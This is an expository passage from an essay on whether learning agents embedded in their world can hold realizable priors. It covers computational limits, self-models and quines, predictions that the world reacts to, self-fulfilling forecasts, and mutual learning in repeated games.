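| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Deterministic polynomial-time sequences | Exponential in general, polynomial on the sequences in the second column |
| The 2016 variant | Environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | Doubly exponential in general, exponential on deterministic polynomial-time sequences |
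| Solomonoff prior | All computable environments | Not computable |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2^n), which passes 10^300 at n = 10. The polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior grows much more slowly, but the bound behind it contains a factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, which is about a trillion for a 20-bit program. These are upper bounds, and Filan and colleagues do not know how far a better algorithm could reduce them.

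### Irreflexivity

Kosoy and Gelb use the term "irreflexivity" for an agent's inability to use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. For example, if the agent has 1,000 steps for each prediction and a hypothesis needs a million, the agent cannot compute the hypothesis's prediction in time.

The limit is on running time, and a slow hypothesis can still be very short. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. A few lines of code can recover the message by searching for the two primes and then decrypting. An agent could store this program, but for large keys the search would take far too long. Gelb writes that an agent cannot "specify" a hypothesis more complex than itself, which is too strong if specifying only means writing it down.

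In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy argue that if the environment has a higher computational complexity than the learning algorithm, no easily computed hypothesis available to the algorithm can describe the environment perfectly. They consider this unavoidable for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent and can support other agents that are more complex. They compare this to Solomonoff induction, which would need a halting oracle to run but has no halting oracles among its hypotheses.

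But a world that takes a lot of computation to run does not necessarily produce observations that take a lot of computation to predict. A computer may run a trillion steps of a calculation whose result never affects anything the agent sees. It may also run an inefficient program when a much faster one could give the same output. To conclude that the prior leaves out the truth, one has to show that the agent's observations depend on the long calculation and that no hypothesis within the agent's computing limit gives them the same probabilities as the true one. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* describes a premise that could help show this, Stephen Wolfram's thesis that the outcome of some computations can only be learned by going through every step. One would still have to show that the agent's observations depend on such a computation.

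This is easiest to show when the agent observes a more powerful computer. An agent that can only run programs of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps per symbol could watch a machine print the billion-step sequence described above. None of the agent's hypotheses would then be true, and the proof makes no assumption about physics. For the rest of the world, the conclusion depends on how much computation it takes to simulate the relevant physics.

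A hypothesis that the predictor has time to compute may predict well without being true. A gas law, for example, gives the pressure in a container without tracking individual molecules. If the underlying motion is deterministic, a prior that contains only such statistical laws is still misspecified under the strict definition, because the true environment gives each exact outcome a probability of zero or one.

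Irreflexivity also matters less if an agent can learn that a hypothesis is true without running it. A commenter on Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* constructed a case where this is possible. Someone who replied accepted the point but said such cases are rare outside contrived examples.

### Can an ideal theory guide a limited agent?

The predictors with the broadest guarantees need more computation than any real agent has. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, a post first written as a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this pattern makes such theories nearly useless to real agents. Given a set S of practical strategies, the theory recommends a rule R that searches all of S and follows the strategy that has done best so far, or a weighted average of the strategies.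 R does well because it can draw on every strategy in S, but it usually takes too much computation to belong to S itself. Solomonoff induction, for example, draws on all computable predictors but is uncomputable. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved, competes with all polynomial-time strategies but takes longer than polynomial time.

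Any real agent is a single member of S. If it averages over models or prefers simple ones, it does so within that one strategy. On this view, the theory describes only the extra benefit of doing these things on a scale that no agent can manage. nostalgebraist also rejects the common reply that good agents approximate the ideal. A strong chess player will often choose the same move as someone who consults every possible chess player and weights their advice by past results, but the strong player is not consulting anyone, even approximately.

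One commenter replied that this was like saying we need airplanes and not fluid dynamics. He added that no method can compress every possible file, yet people compress files every day because real data have structure, and the general theory is still worth having. Another commenter brought up minimax search, which plays chess perfectly by examining every continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do this, but a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well. In this case, the practical design appears to have come from the impractical ideal.

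nostalgebraist answered that the same ideal can be the limit of many different procedures, and that some of them are poor when cut short. He used series for π as an illustration. Ten terms of Leibniz's series, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − …, give 3.04, while ten terms of a series known to Madhava of Sangamagrama give 3.14159. Both converge to π, so convergence cannot explain why one is so much better after ten terms. Sterkenburg's complaint that almost any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction supports him here.

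Defenders of the ideal have a better case when they treat it as a starting point to replace later. Hutter argues that AIXI reduces the problem of intelligence to computational questions, and that a formal theory can be a large step forward even if nobody can compute it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defends a similar approach in cognitive science. Researchers first work out the optimal way to perform a task, then use the differences from human behaviour to identify limits such as a small memory. They build those limits into a new optimal model and repeat the process. The ideal is useful because its failures show researchers which limits to add, but the model that eventually explains the behaviour includes those limits.

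The theory of mixtures also applies directly to some agents that can be built. Averaging a thousand fast forecasters is practical for an agent with enough computing time to run them all. With equal weights, the total log loss of this average exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most ten bits, whatever the data. The average is itself just one more program, as nostalgebraist points out, but this bound still explains why that program performs well compared with its members. The bound does not show whether the same computing time would be better used on a thousand fast hypotheses or on a single slow one.

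## Can an agent hold a complete model of a world that contains it or its copies?

An agent may be able to store a program that is too slow for it to run, but the most popular argument against realizable priors is that an embedded agent cannot even store a complete model of its world. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment has to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent, which leaves no room for the rest of the world. The post *AIXI and Existential Despair* similarly argues that an agent cannot completely simulate the physical environment that contains it, and so can never confirm that a physical model of the world predicts correctly.

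Whether an agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains it or its copies depends on what "complete model" means, because different kinds of model have different limits. It could mean a record of the world's present state, a description from which someone could work out that state, or a simulation that works it out.

### Counting states

Suppose a world consists of five bits, three of which make up an agent. The agent has 2^3 = 8 possible states and the world has 2^5 = 32. If each state of the agent represents one state of the world, at least 24 states of the world are not represented.

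This is true even though the agent's three bits are more than enough to store the two bits outside it. Suppose the agent's first two bits are meant to copy the outside bits. If the agent is in state 101 and the copy is correct, the outside bits are 10 and the state of the whole world is 10110. But the agent could also be in state 101 when the outside bits are 00, 01 or 11, and then the copy is wrong. The copy is correct in 8 of the 32 world states, and the agent cannot tell these from the other 24 from its own three bits alone.

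Thomas Breuer proved a general version in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether or not it involves chance. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) explains that this holds even for a measuring device with enough capacity to encode everything outside it, because the device's state alone does not show whether that state matches what is outside.

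An agent that makes up less than half of its world cannot even hold a separate record for each state of the outside. In a world of seven bits, for example, a three-bit agent has eight possible states, while the four bits outside it have sixteen.

These results are about every state a world could be in, but a realizable prior only has to include the world's actual history. Suppose a five-bit world contains a three-bit agent whose bits stay at 101 forever, while the two outside bits cycle through 00, 01, 10, 11. That one sentence describes the world's entire infinite history, including the agent, and the agent could use 101 as a label for it.

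However, the label counts as a description only if something fixes its meaning. Otherwise a single bit could stand for an encyclopedia. The usual solution is to choose a universal machine and count the bits in the shortest program that makes it print the full history, as Legg does for sequences. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses the agent's environment as that machine, assuming that the environment can run any program. A description then counts as short only if the environment could expand it into the full history.

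Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A string of a billion zeros does, but there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An agent therefore cannot store a description of most conceivable worlds that are much larger than it is. Its actual world may be an exception if the laws of physics and the starting conditions are simple enough, but we can't determine whether they are by counting programs.

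### Programs that contain their own text

Even a short description of the world has to cover the agent, and the agent contains the description. It may seem that the description must therefore contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on forever. Quines show that this is not so. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. Here is one in English:

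Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write down the instruction itself, including the quotation marks.

*Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes a self-printing program as two halves, Alice and Bob, that print each other. Alice contains Bob's text and prints it. Bob cannot also contain Alice's text, because two texts cannot each contain the whole of the other. Instead, Bob takes the text that Alice printed and computes the program that would print it, which is Alice. If Bob is 1,000 characters long, Alice is slightly longer, and the whole program is a little over 2,000 characters.

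Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the method. For any task that a program can perform on a text, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. According to *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009), this means we can write a program as if its full text were already available. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructed a self-reproducing program, long before anyone had built a computer. John von Neumann later designed a self-copying machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. His design refuted an earlier argument, described in Wolpert's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself.

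Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the recursion theorem to prove that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. He adds that this does not let the system predict everything it will do, because no program can solve the halting problem. In a quine, a program that prints its own source code, the programmer supplies the description. A system that instead tried to find its description by measuring itself would generally disturb the state it was measuring, and quantum physics sets a lower limit on that disturbance.

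The same method works for a whole world. An agent can describe everything except the memory that stores the description, then add a rule that fills the gap with the description itself. The agent still needs enough room for a compressed description of everything else, but including its own copy of the description takes only the few extra lines of the rule.

Demski and Garrabrant use quines in their five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has a complete model of a very small world. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. The agent and its universe are short programs that can refer to each other's full text. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five would bring it more money than taking the ten. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise.

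One statement the agent could try to prove is "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If the agent found a proof, it would take the five, and the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. Its model of the world has no gaps, but it still chooses badly because it has no sound way to reason about an action it will not take.

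### Storing a model and running it

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. One is that somebody could tell the agent what it was about to do, and the agent could then do the opposite. The other is irreflexivity, which makes the agent "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", where "big" refers to computing time, not storage.

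Suppose an agent decides what to do by simulating itself in the same situation and checking what it chooses. The simulated agent also begins by simulating itself, as does the agent inside that simulation, and so on, so none of them ever reaches a decision. With a deadline, the agents can finish if the last one falls back on a default choice. For example, if the original agent has 1,000 steps and each simulation takes ten steps to set up, the first simulated agent gets 990 steps, the one inside it gets 980, and the hundredth gets none, so it uses the default. But every simulated agent then has less time than the original, so the original has not simulated itself exactly.

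Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, offers a proof that self-simulation always takes extra time. Determining whether an arbitrary machine halts within T steps may require following it for T steps and then using at least one more to report the answer. Sung concludes that no machine limited to T steps can decide whether it will itself halt within T steps. This does not follow, because a machine that prints "I halt within 1,000 steps" and halts after twenty is correct without simulating anything. The bound applies to a method that must work for every machine, but an agent reasoning about itself only needs a method that works for one.

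Wolpert proves that a computer can simulate a universe that contains it, under two assumptions. A program must be able to calculate how the universe evolves, and the universe must contain a computer that can run any program and can always add more memory. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program that takes the state of everything outside the computer and outputs the state of the whole universe, including the computer, at a chosen later time. Wolpert also considers the objection, made in *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), that such a simulation could never finish because the simulated universe would contain a simulated computer that also had to simulate the universe, and so on without end.

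One of Wolpert's examples shows how the computer avoids the regress. Suppose the chosen time is noon. The computer records the state of its surroundings in the morning and then works in isolation. It only counts until noon, so its own state at noon is easy to write down. After noon, it calculates the surroundings' state at noon and adds this to the record of its own state. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. He also shows that a computer can repeat the procedure in small steps to calculate a series of past states of its universe.

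Wolpert proves that the computer can never finish calculating the state of the universe at noon until after noon. If it had finished by noon, its memory at noon would contain a full record of the universe at noon. But the universe consists of that memory and everything else, so the memory would have to be larger than itself. The computer also needs far more memory than a small agent in a large world would have. In the example, it starts by storing the complete state of its surroundings, and it needs more memory for each state it calculates.

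A Bayesian agent only needs a probability for its next observation, which may take much less computation than the full state of the world. For instance, an agent watching a thermometer can forecast the next reading without calculating what its own memory will contain.

### "Me, twice"

A world that consists of an agent and its identical twin has a description hardly longer than that of the agent alone, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle to a complete model. The description contains the agent's program, the number two and the twins' positions. To predict what the agent will observe, it must also specify which twin is the agent. This takes one bit for two copies and about twenty for a million. The agent may have no way to find out which copy it is. Wolpert argues that if a computer were simulating us exactly, we could not determine by experiment whether we were the originals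 or the simulated instances.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* places a second AIXI outside the first one's hypothesis class because no program can compute what AIXI will do. Size is not the reason, since the definition of AIXI fits on one line.

Even when a program can compute what the twin will do, the agent may be unable to do so before it has to act. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, two robots with the same program and the same experiences each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each robot gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A Bayesian agent evaluates an action by predicting how its environment, including the twin, will respond, so it has to compute the twin's choice before making its own. The twin runs the same program, so it tries to compute the agent's choice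 first. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents that try to run each other's computations end up in an infinite loop.

The agent could avoid the loop by reasoning that identical programs with identical inputs produce identical outputs. It would then compare 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, without simulating anything. This amounts to using the hypothesis that the other robot mirrors its moves. That hypothesis is short, quick to compute and correct in every round the twins play.

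However, the same rounds fit equally well with another hypothesis, that the twin's move would have stayed the same even if the agent had chosen differently. Under this hypothesis, defecting always earns more. Observation cannot decide between the hypotheses because the robots never make different moves. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whether the agent controls both robots depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". The agent's prior can therefore give positive probability to everything that happens and still not determine what the agent should do.

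If the twins have different experiences, the agent cannot assume that its twin will make the same move. It may have to run its own program on the twin's observations, which takes as long as making a full decision itself. Two different agents that learn about each other have an even harder problem.

### Must a part be smaller than the whole?

Some critics of the size argument reject its premise that an agent must be smaller than its world. Many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can represent the whole in full detail. Likewise, the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, but doubling pairs each whole number with its own even number.

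Both examples depend on infinity. A perfect map of a country, laid on the ground there, would have to show itself, with a smaller map on it, and so on. With real ink, the nested maps soon become smaller than a dot of ink. An agent with finite memory has the same limitation. In a finite world, a part has fewer possible states than the whole whenever the rest of the world can vary.

A better objection is that two programs can behave identically and have very different lengths. Suppose a 3,000-line program describes a world, and 1,000 of those lines describe the agent's behaviour. The agent might run a different, 5,000-line program that behaves exactly like those 1,000 lines and also contains the 3,000-line description of the world. The agent's program is then longer than a program that describes its world.

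This shows that comparing program lengths cannot prove that an agent is too small to hold an accurate model. But although the 3,000-line program accurately predicts the agent's behaviour, it does not reproduce the 5,000 lines in the agent's memory, so it is not a complete record of the physical world.

### What finite memory rules out

Finite memory limits what an agent can learn more than it limits what its prior can include. Suppose the fixed wiring of the three-bit agent in the seven-bit world contains the laws of that world, leaving all three bits free for what the agent learns. The agent does not know the state of the four outside bits. A prior that makes all sixteen possible states equally likely is a very short rule, and it is realizable because it gives the true state a probability of one sixteenth.

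Suppose that the agent's observations eventually reveal all four bits. An exact Bayesian would become certain of the true state of the world, whichever it was. That requires sixteen different final memory states, but the agent has only eight. It must therefore treat some different worlds as the same, even though its prior includes all of them and its observations distinguish them.

At a realistic scale, the guarantee is no longer useful. A litre of air contains roughly 10^22 molecules. Suppose the agent knows the laws of physics but is missing one bit of information about each molecule. It can use a short rule to spread its belief evenly over all the possibilities, and the resulting prior is realizable. But by the doubling argument, the guarantee then allows up to about 10^22 mistakes, one for each missing bit.

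The size argument therefore shows only that an agent cannot keep an exact record of a world with more independent detail than it can store. This memory limit has little to do with being part of the world, since an outside observer with three bits of memory could not keep track of four unknown bits either.

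## Can a prediction be right when the world reacts to it?

Suppose someone is drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Whatever route the mapmaker draws will be wrong, even with more memory or a faster computer. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show that when a map is part of the world, different maps create different worlds.

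Putnam's theorem also has more force when the world reacts to predictions. Builders who read each forecast and do the opposite are producing Putnam's bad sequence on purpose, whereas a world that ignores the predictor would produce it only by coincidence.

### A chooser who wants to surprise

A forecaster can often protect a self-defeating prediction by keeping it secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a case in which secrecy does not help. A predictor tries to infer which of several options a chooser will take, and Scriven makes three assumptions about the chooser:

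- The chooser is rational and able to take any of the options.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to the chooser than the difference between the best option and the worst.
- The chooser knows what data the predictor has, and has time to work out what they imply before choosing.

Suppose the data implied that the chooser would take option A. The chooser would work this out and take a different option, making the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the data must imply either a false prediction or none. He thinks this is compatible with determinism, since we could still explain the choice afterwards. He adds that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive. The chooser could also pick at random, but with two options the predictor would then be right half the time.

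Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had time to finish calculating, and the chooser needs time to duplicate that calculation. But each calculation has to take account of the other, so the time that one of them needs depends on how much the other has.

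For example, suppose the predictor and the chooser each need ten more steps than the other uses. If the predictor has 2,000 steps and the chooser has 1,000, the predictor finishes, the chooser does not, and the prediction is correct. If the numbers are swapped, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess. They cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could ever have enough time, and they treated Scriven's conclusion as evidence against it.

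They also considered a chooser who can postpone the choice for as long as necessary. If the predictor can postpone the prediction in the same way, neither ever stops calculating, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

They did accept that for every predictor there is some chooser it cannot predict, which is weaker than the conclusion Scriven wanted, that there is a single chooser no predictor can predict. The weaker claim resembles the result about computing time, that every predictor fails on some sequence that takes slightly more computation than the predictor uses. So when the chooser has to duplicate a secret prediction, Scriven's argument gives the chooser a motive to produce such a sequence, but the predictor still fails because it lacks time.

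### Boxes that do the opposite

If the predictor has to announce its prediction, the chooser no longer needs to calculate anything. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes an imaginary box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. An engineer could build this box in a deterministic world.

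The box seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of a deterministic universe could predict its whole future. Ismael defines a "natural oracle" as a part of the universe that can predict all future events from its knowledge of the past. If natural oracles were possible, we could make one predict what the box will do and reveal that prediction to the box. The box would then do the opposite, which contradicts the assumption that the oracle is never wrong. Ismael concludes that determinism does not make natural oracles possible.

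Her explanation is that only the total state of the world determines what happens next. In Newtonian physics, whatever past events an observer lists, there could be another object whose pull would change the next event. An observer inside the world can keep adding to the list but can never establish that it is complete. In relativity, a flash of light that is now 300,000 kilometres away will arrive in one second, and no signal could warn the observer before then. Rummens and Cuypers, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), similarly distinguish what an observer outside the universe could predict from what a part of the universe could.

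This explains why an embedded predictor cannot be certain of the future. But a Bayesian does not need certainty, and can assign probabilities to objects and signals it has not yet observed.

Ismael's other point applies however much the predictor knows about the past. The prediction helps cause the flash, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. Someone who overhears the prediction can say which light will flash. The predictor can work it out too, but if it announces a corrected prediction, the box will respond to the correction. Ismael notes that such effects matter a great deal for forecasts of elections and stock prices, but hardly at all for forecasts of the tides.

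*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a more general result that does not depend on the laws of physics. It starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has a setup, which includes the question someone asks it, and a conclusion, which is yes in some histories and no in others. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup for which the device correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

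Every such device fails to infer at least one yes-or-no quantity. One example is whether its own answer will be no. If it answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes. The device would fail even with unlimited computing power, or if someone had given it the correct answer in advance. The proof does not use the order of events, so it also applies to devices that observe the present or record the past.

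Wolpert then considers two devices that people can set up independently, so that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. At most one of them can infer the other's conclusions. If both could, one person could set up the first device to match the second's answer while another set up the second to give the opposite of the first's. No history could contain both setups, which contradicts the assumption that they are compatible.

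But Wolpert also proves that for any quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it. His theorems require a guarantee that covers every history with the same setup, while a realizable prior only has to give some probability to the history that actually happens.

Breuer's theorem about observers inside the systems they measure does not involve feedback. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, he adds that an observer cannot measure the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) derives a related limit from self-reference. Because the result of an observation is itself a property of the observer, a diagonal argument shows that the observer has some definite properties it cannot observe perfectly.

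### Calibration when outcomes depend on the forecast

Probabilistic forecasts can also fail when the outcome depends on the forecast. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Philip Dawid gave a simple example in a comment on Oakes's paper. Suppose it rains on every day when the forecast probability of rain is below one half, and stays dry on all other days. At least one of these two groups of days continues forever, and within that group the average forecast is always at least one half away from the actual frequency of rain.

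In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that some randomised forecasting methods are almost certain to become calibrated, to within any chosen margin, on every sequence of weather. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and on all earlier forecasts, but not on the outcome of today's random draw.

Foster published a particularly simple version in 1999. The forecaster uses only a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and records whether it rained more or less often than each probability on the days it was used. There is always either a probability with no accumulated error or a neighbouring pair in which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the pair at random, giving more chance to the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would increase the lower forecast's error and reduce the higher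 one's, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, and a finer list makes the remaining error smaller.

Randomising would help a predictor against Scriven's chooser, who knows the predictor's data and method but cannot calculate the result of a random draw. It would not help the mapmaker, because the builders see the finished map.

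Calibration is also a modest achievement. On the sequence 010101..., a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated but never notices the pattern.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Many reactions to a forecast are milder than the box's. Suppose turnout in an election, as a share of the electorate, is 0.7 minus 0.4 times the published forecast, because people are less likely to vote if they expect a crowd. A forecast of 0.6 produces a turnout of 0.46. A forecast of 0.5 produces a turnout of 0.5, so it is correct even though everybody has read it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

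In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions. The outcome has to stay within fixed limits, and a small change in the forecast must never make the outcome jump. Turnout, expressed as a fraction, cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so turnout minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. Since this difference cannot jump, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

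A forecaster may not find a correct forecast even when one exists. The table shows what happens when a forecaster always publishes the previous election's turnout as the forecast. In the stronger reaction, turnout is 1.25 minus 1.5 times the forecast, kept between 0 and 1. This reaction also has a fixed point at 0.5.

| Election | Forecast, milder reaction | Turnout | Forecast, stronger reaction | Turnout |
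|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the milder reaction, each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge. With the stronger reaction, the errors grow until the forecasts swing between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows that turnout depends linearly on the forecast can do much better, because they can work out the line from the first two elections and forecast 0.5 for the third.

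Some reactions have several fixed points. Scriven's example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a president announcing a depression. If 5 per cent of a bank's customers withdraw their money when they expect few withdrawals, and 90 per cent do when they expect many, both figures are correct forecasts, so a forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Ismael describes the extreme case, in which someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display. Any answer will be true, so the predictor is free to choose the one whose effects it prefers. She thinks decisions are similar, because whatever people decide, they are right that they have decided it.

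If the outcome can jump, there may be no fixed point. Scriven objected that Simon's result fails when voters react to whether a candidate is ahead. Suppose 52 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but 5 per cent of the electorate will desert her if she is forecast to win. She gets 47 per cent of the vote if the forecast is above 50 per cent and 52 per cent otherwise, so no forecast is right. If only 1 per cent would desert her, a forecast of 51 per cent would be right.

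Scriven also argued that his chooser could defy a statistical prediction. If the predictor says that the chooser will take certain options r per cent of the time, the chooser can take them 100 − r per cent of the time. But if r = 50, 100 − r is also 50, and the prediction comes true. By the argument from continuity, the chooser needs a discontinuous rule to defy every such prediction.

Suppose Ismael's box receives a predicted probability that it will flash green, and flashes green if the number is below 0.5 and red otherwise. No prediction is then correct, because any number below 0.5 makes green certain and any other number makes red certain. But if the box flips a fair coin when the number is exactly 0.5, then 0.5 is correct. Nash equilibrium in game theory and reflective oracles both use chance to remove such contradictions. A little noise in the box would have the same effect. If it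 sometimes misreads numbers close to 0.5, its chance of flashing green falls smoothly from one to zero as the number rises, so at some point the chance equals the number and the prediction is correct.

### Can the prior include a box that defies it?

A prior can include the true hypothesis about the box even if no announcement about the box is ever right. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to four hypotheses: the box always flashes green, it always flashes red, it flashes the colour that the agent announces, or it flashes the other colour. The agent announces green and the box flashes red, which leaves the second and fourth hypotheses. The agent then announces red and the box flashes green, which leaves only the fourth. The prior was realizable and the agent now knows how the box works, but it still cannot announce the right colour.

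This is possible because each hypothesis takes the announcement as an input and specifies what will happen after it. AIXI's hypotheses also take the agent's actions as inputs, so the rule for the box is a very short program in AIXI's class. Similarly, the mapmaker's prior can include the hypothesis that the builders will avoid whatever route the map shows.

The box might always flash the colour to which the learner gave a probability of one half or less. If the learner's hypotheses only generate sequences of flashes and don't depend on its announcements, they cannot include this rule. The box then produces the learner's bad sequence, which no hypothesis in the class predicts well. The learner could avoid this by using hypotheses that take its announcements as inputs.

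Taking announcements as inputs is not enough if the box reacts to the agent's beliefs before the agent announces anything. If the box duplicates the agent's calculation, a hypothesis that simulates the box must also simulate the agent. The agent then runs out of time, as Lewis and Richardson's predictor does.

If the box could instead read the agent's final belief, more computing time would not help. Suppose the box flashes green exactly when the agent's probability of green is below 0.5. An agent that knew this rule and its own belief would have to be certain of green if its probability was below 0.5, and certain of red otherwise. No probability meets both conditions, so the agent cannot believe the truth about the box. This contradiction arises only if the box reads the belief with perfect precision. If the reading has any symmetrical error, an agent that gives green a probability of exactly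 0.5 is right about the box.

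## Can learning agents include one another in their priors?

A box that always contradicts an agent follows a fixed rule, and the agent can learn that rule even if it can never announce the right colour. Two agents learning about each other may have no fixed rule to find, because each changes its behaviour as it learns, which changes what the other has to predict. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, writes that "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned".

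Game theorists study this question using repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round and see all past moves. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player is actually using. This is the realizability condition applied to an environment that includes another player.

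### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players whose priors contain a grain of truth learn to predict each other. If they also maximise their expected payoffs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

The learning half of the theorem follows from the result of Blackwell and Dubins. A player who knows their own strategy and has a prior over the other player's strategies thereby assigns a probability to every possible course of the game. If the prior has a grain of truth, these probabilities dominate the true ones, so the player's forecasts of the whole future merge with the true probabilities.

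Each player is then choosing a best response to a forecast that is nearly right. But a player may still be wrong about how the other would react to moves that nobody makes. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by changing the strategies at points that play never reaches to match what the players expect there. The altered strategies form an approximate equilibrium and produce almost the same moves.

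The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational. But the theorem assumes the grain of truth, and it is hard to see how the players would get it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the task as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to priors over that class. If the best responses fall outside the class, rational players will use strategies that their opponents gave zero probability.

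A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium trivially meets the condition, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an example from Kalai and Lehrer, to illustrate a class that works. Suppose, as with the twin robots, that each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5. The class contains only "grim trigger" strategies. Each cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One member of the class never defects first.

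The best response to any prior over this class is also in the class. Once somebody has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best reply is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to choose when to defect, and each choice, including never, corresponds to a grim trigger strategy.

For example, suppose each player gives probability 1/2 to the other never defecting first, 1/4 to a first defection in round 1, 1/8 to round 2, and so on. Each round's payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Defecting now is worth at most 14 points, 5 in this round and 9 from all later rounds. Cooperating until the other defects is worth 30 points if the other never does, so its expected value is at least 15. Both players therefore cooperate in round 1, and the same comparison holds in every later round. After ten rounds, each correctly gives probability 0.999 to the other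 never defecting first.

Other priors lead to other equilibria. A player who is nearly certain that the opponent will first defect in round 10 will defect in round 9, and both will then defect forever. The example works for every prior over the class, but the class is narrow. It excludes strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The players also already know which game they are playing.

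### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the sides are the same and loses one if they differ. Suppose the matcher is sure the mismatcher will show tails, and so shows tails. If the mismatcher predicts this, she shows heads, and the matcher's prediction is wrong.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, point out that the two players' confident predictions can never both be right in this game. Every outcome has a loser, and a rational player who had foreseen that loss would have shown the other side.

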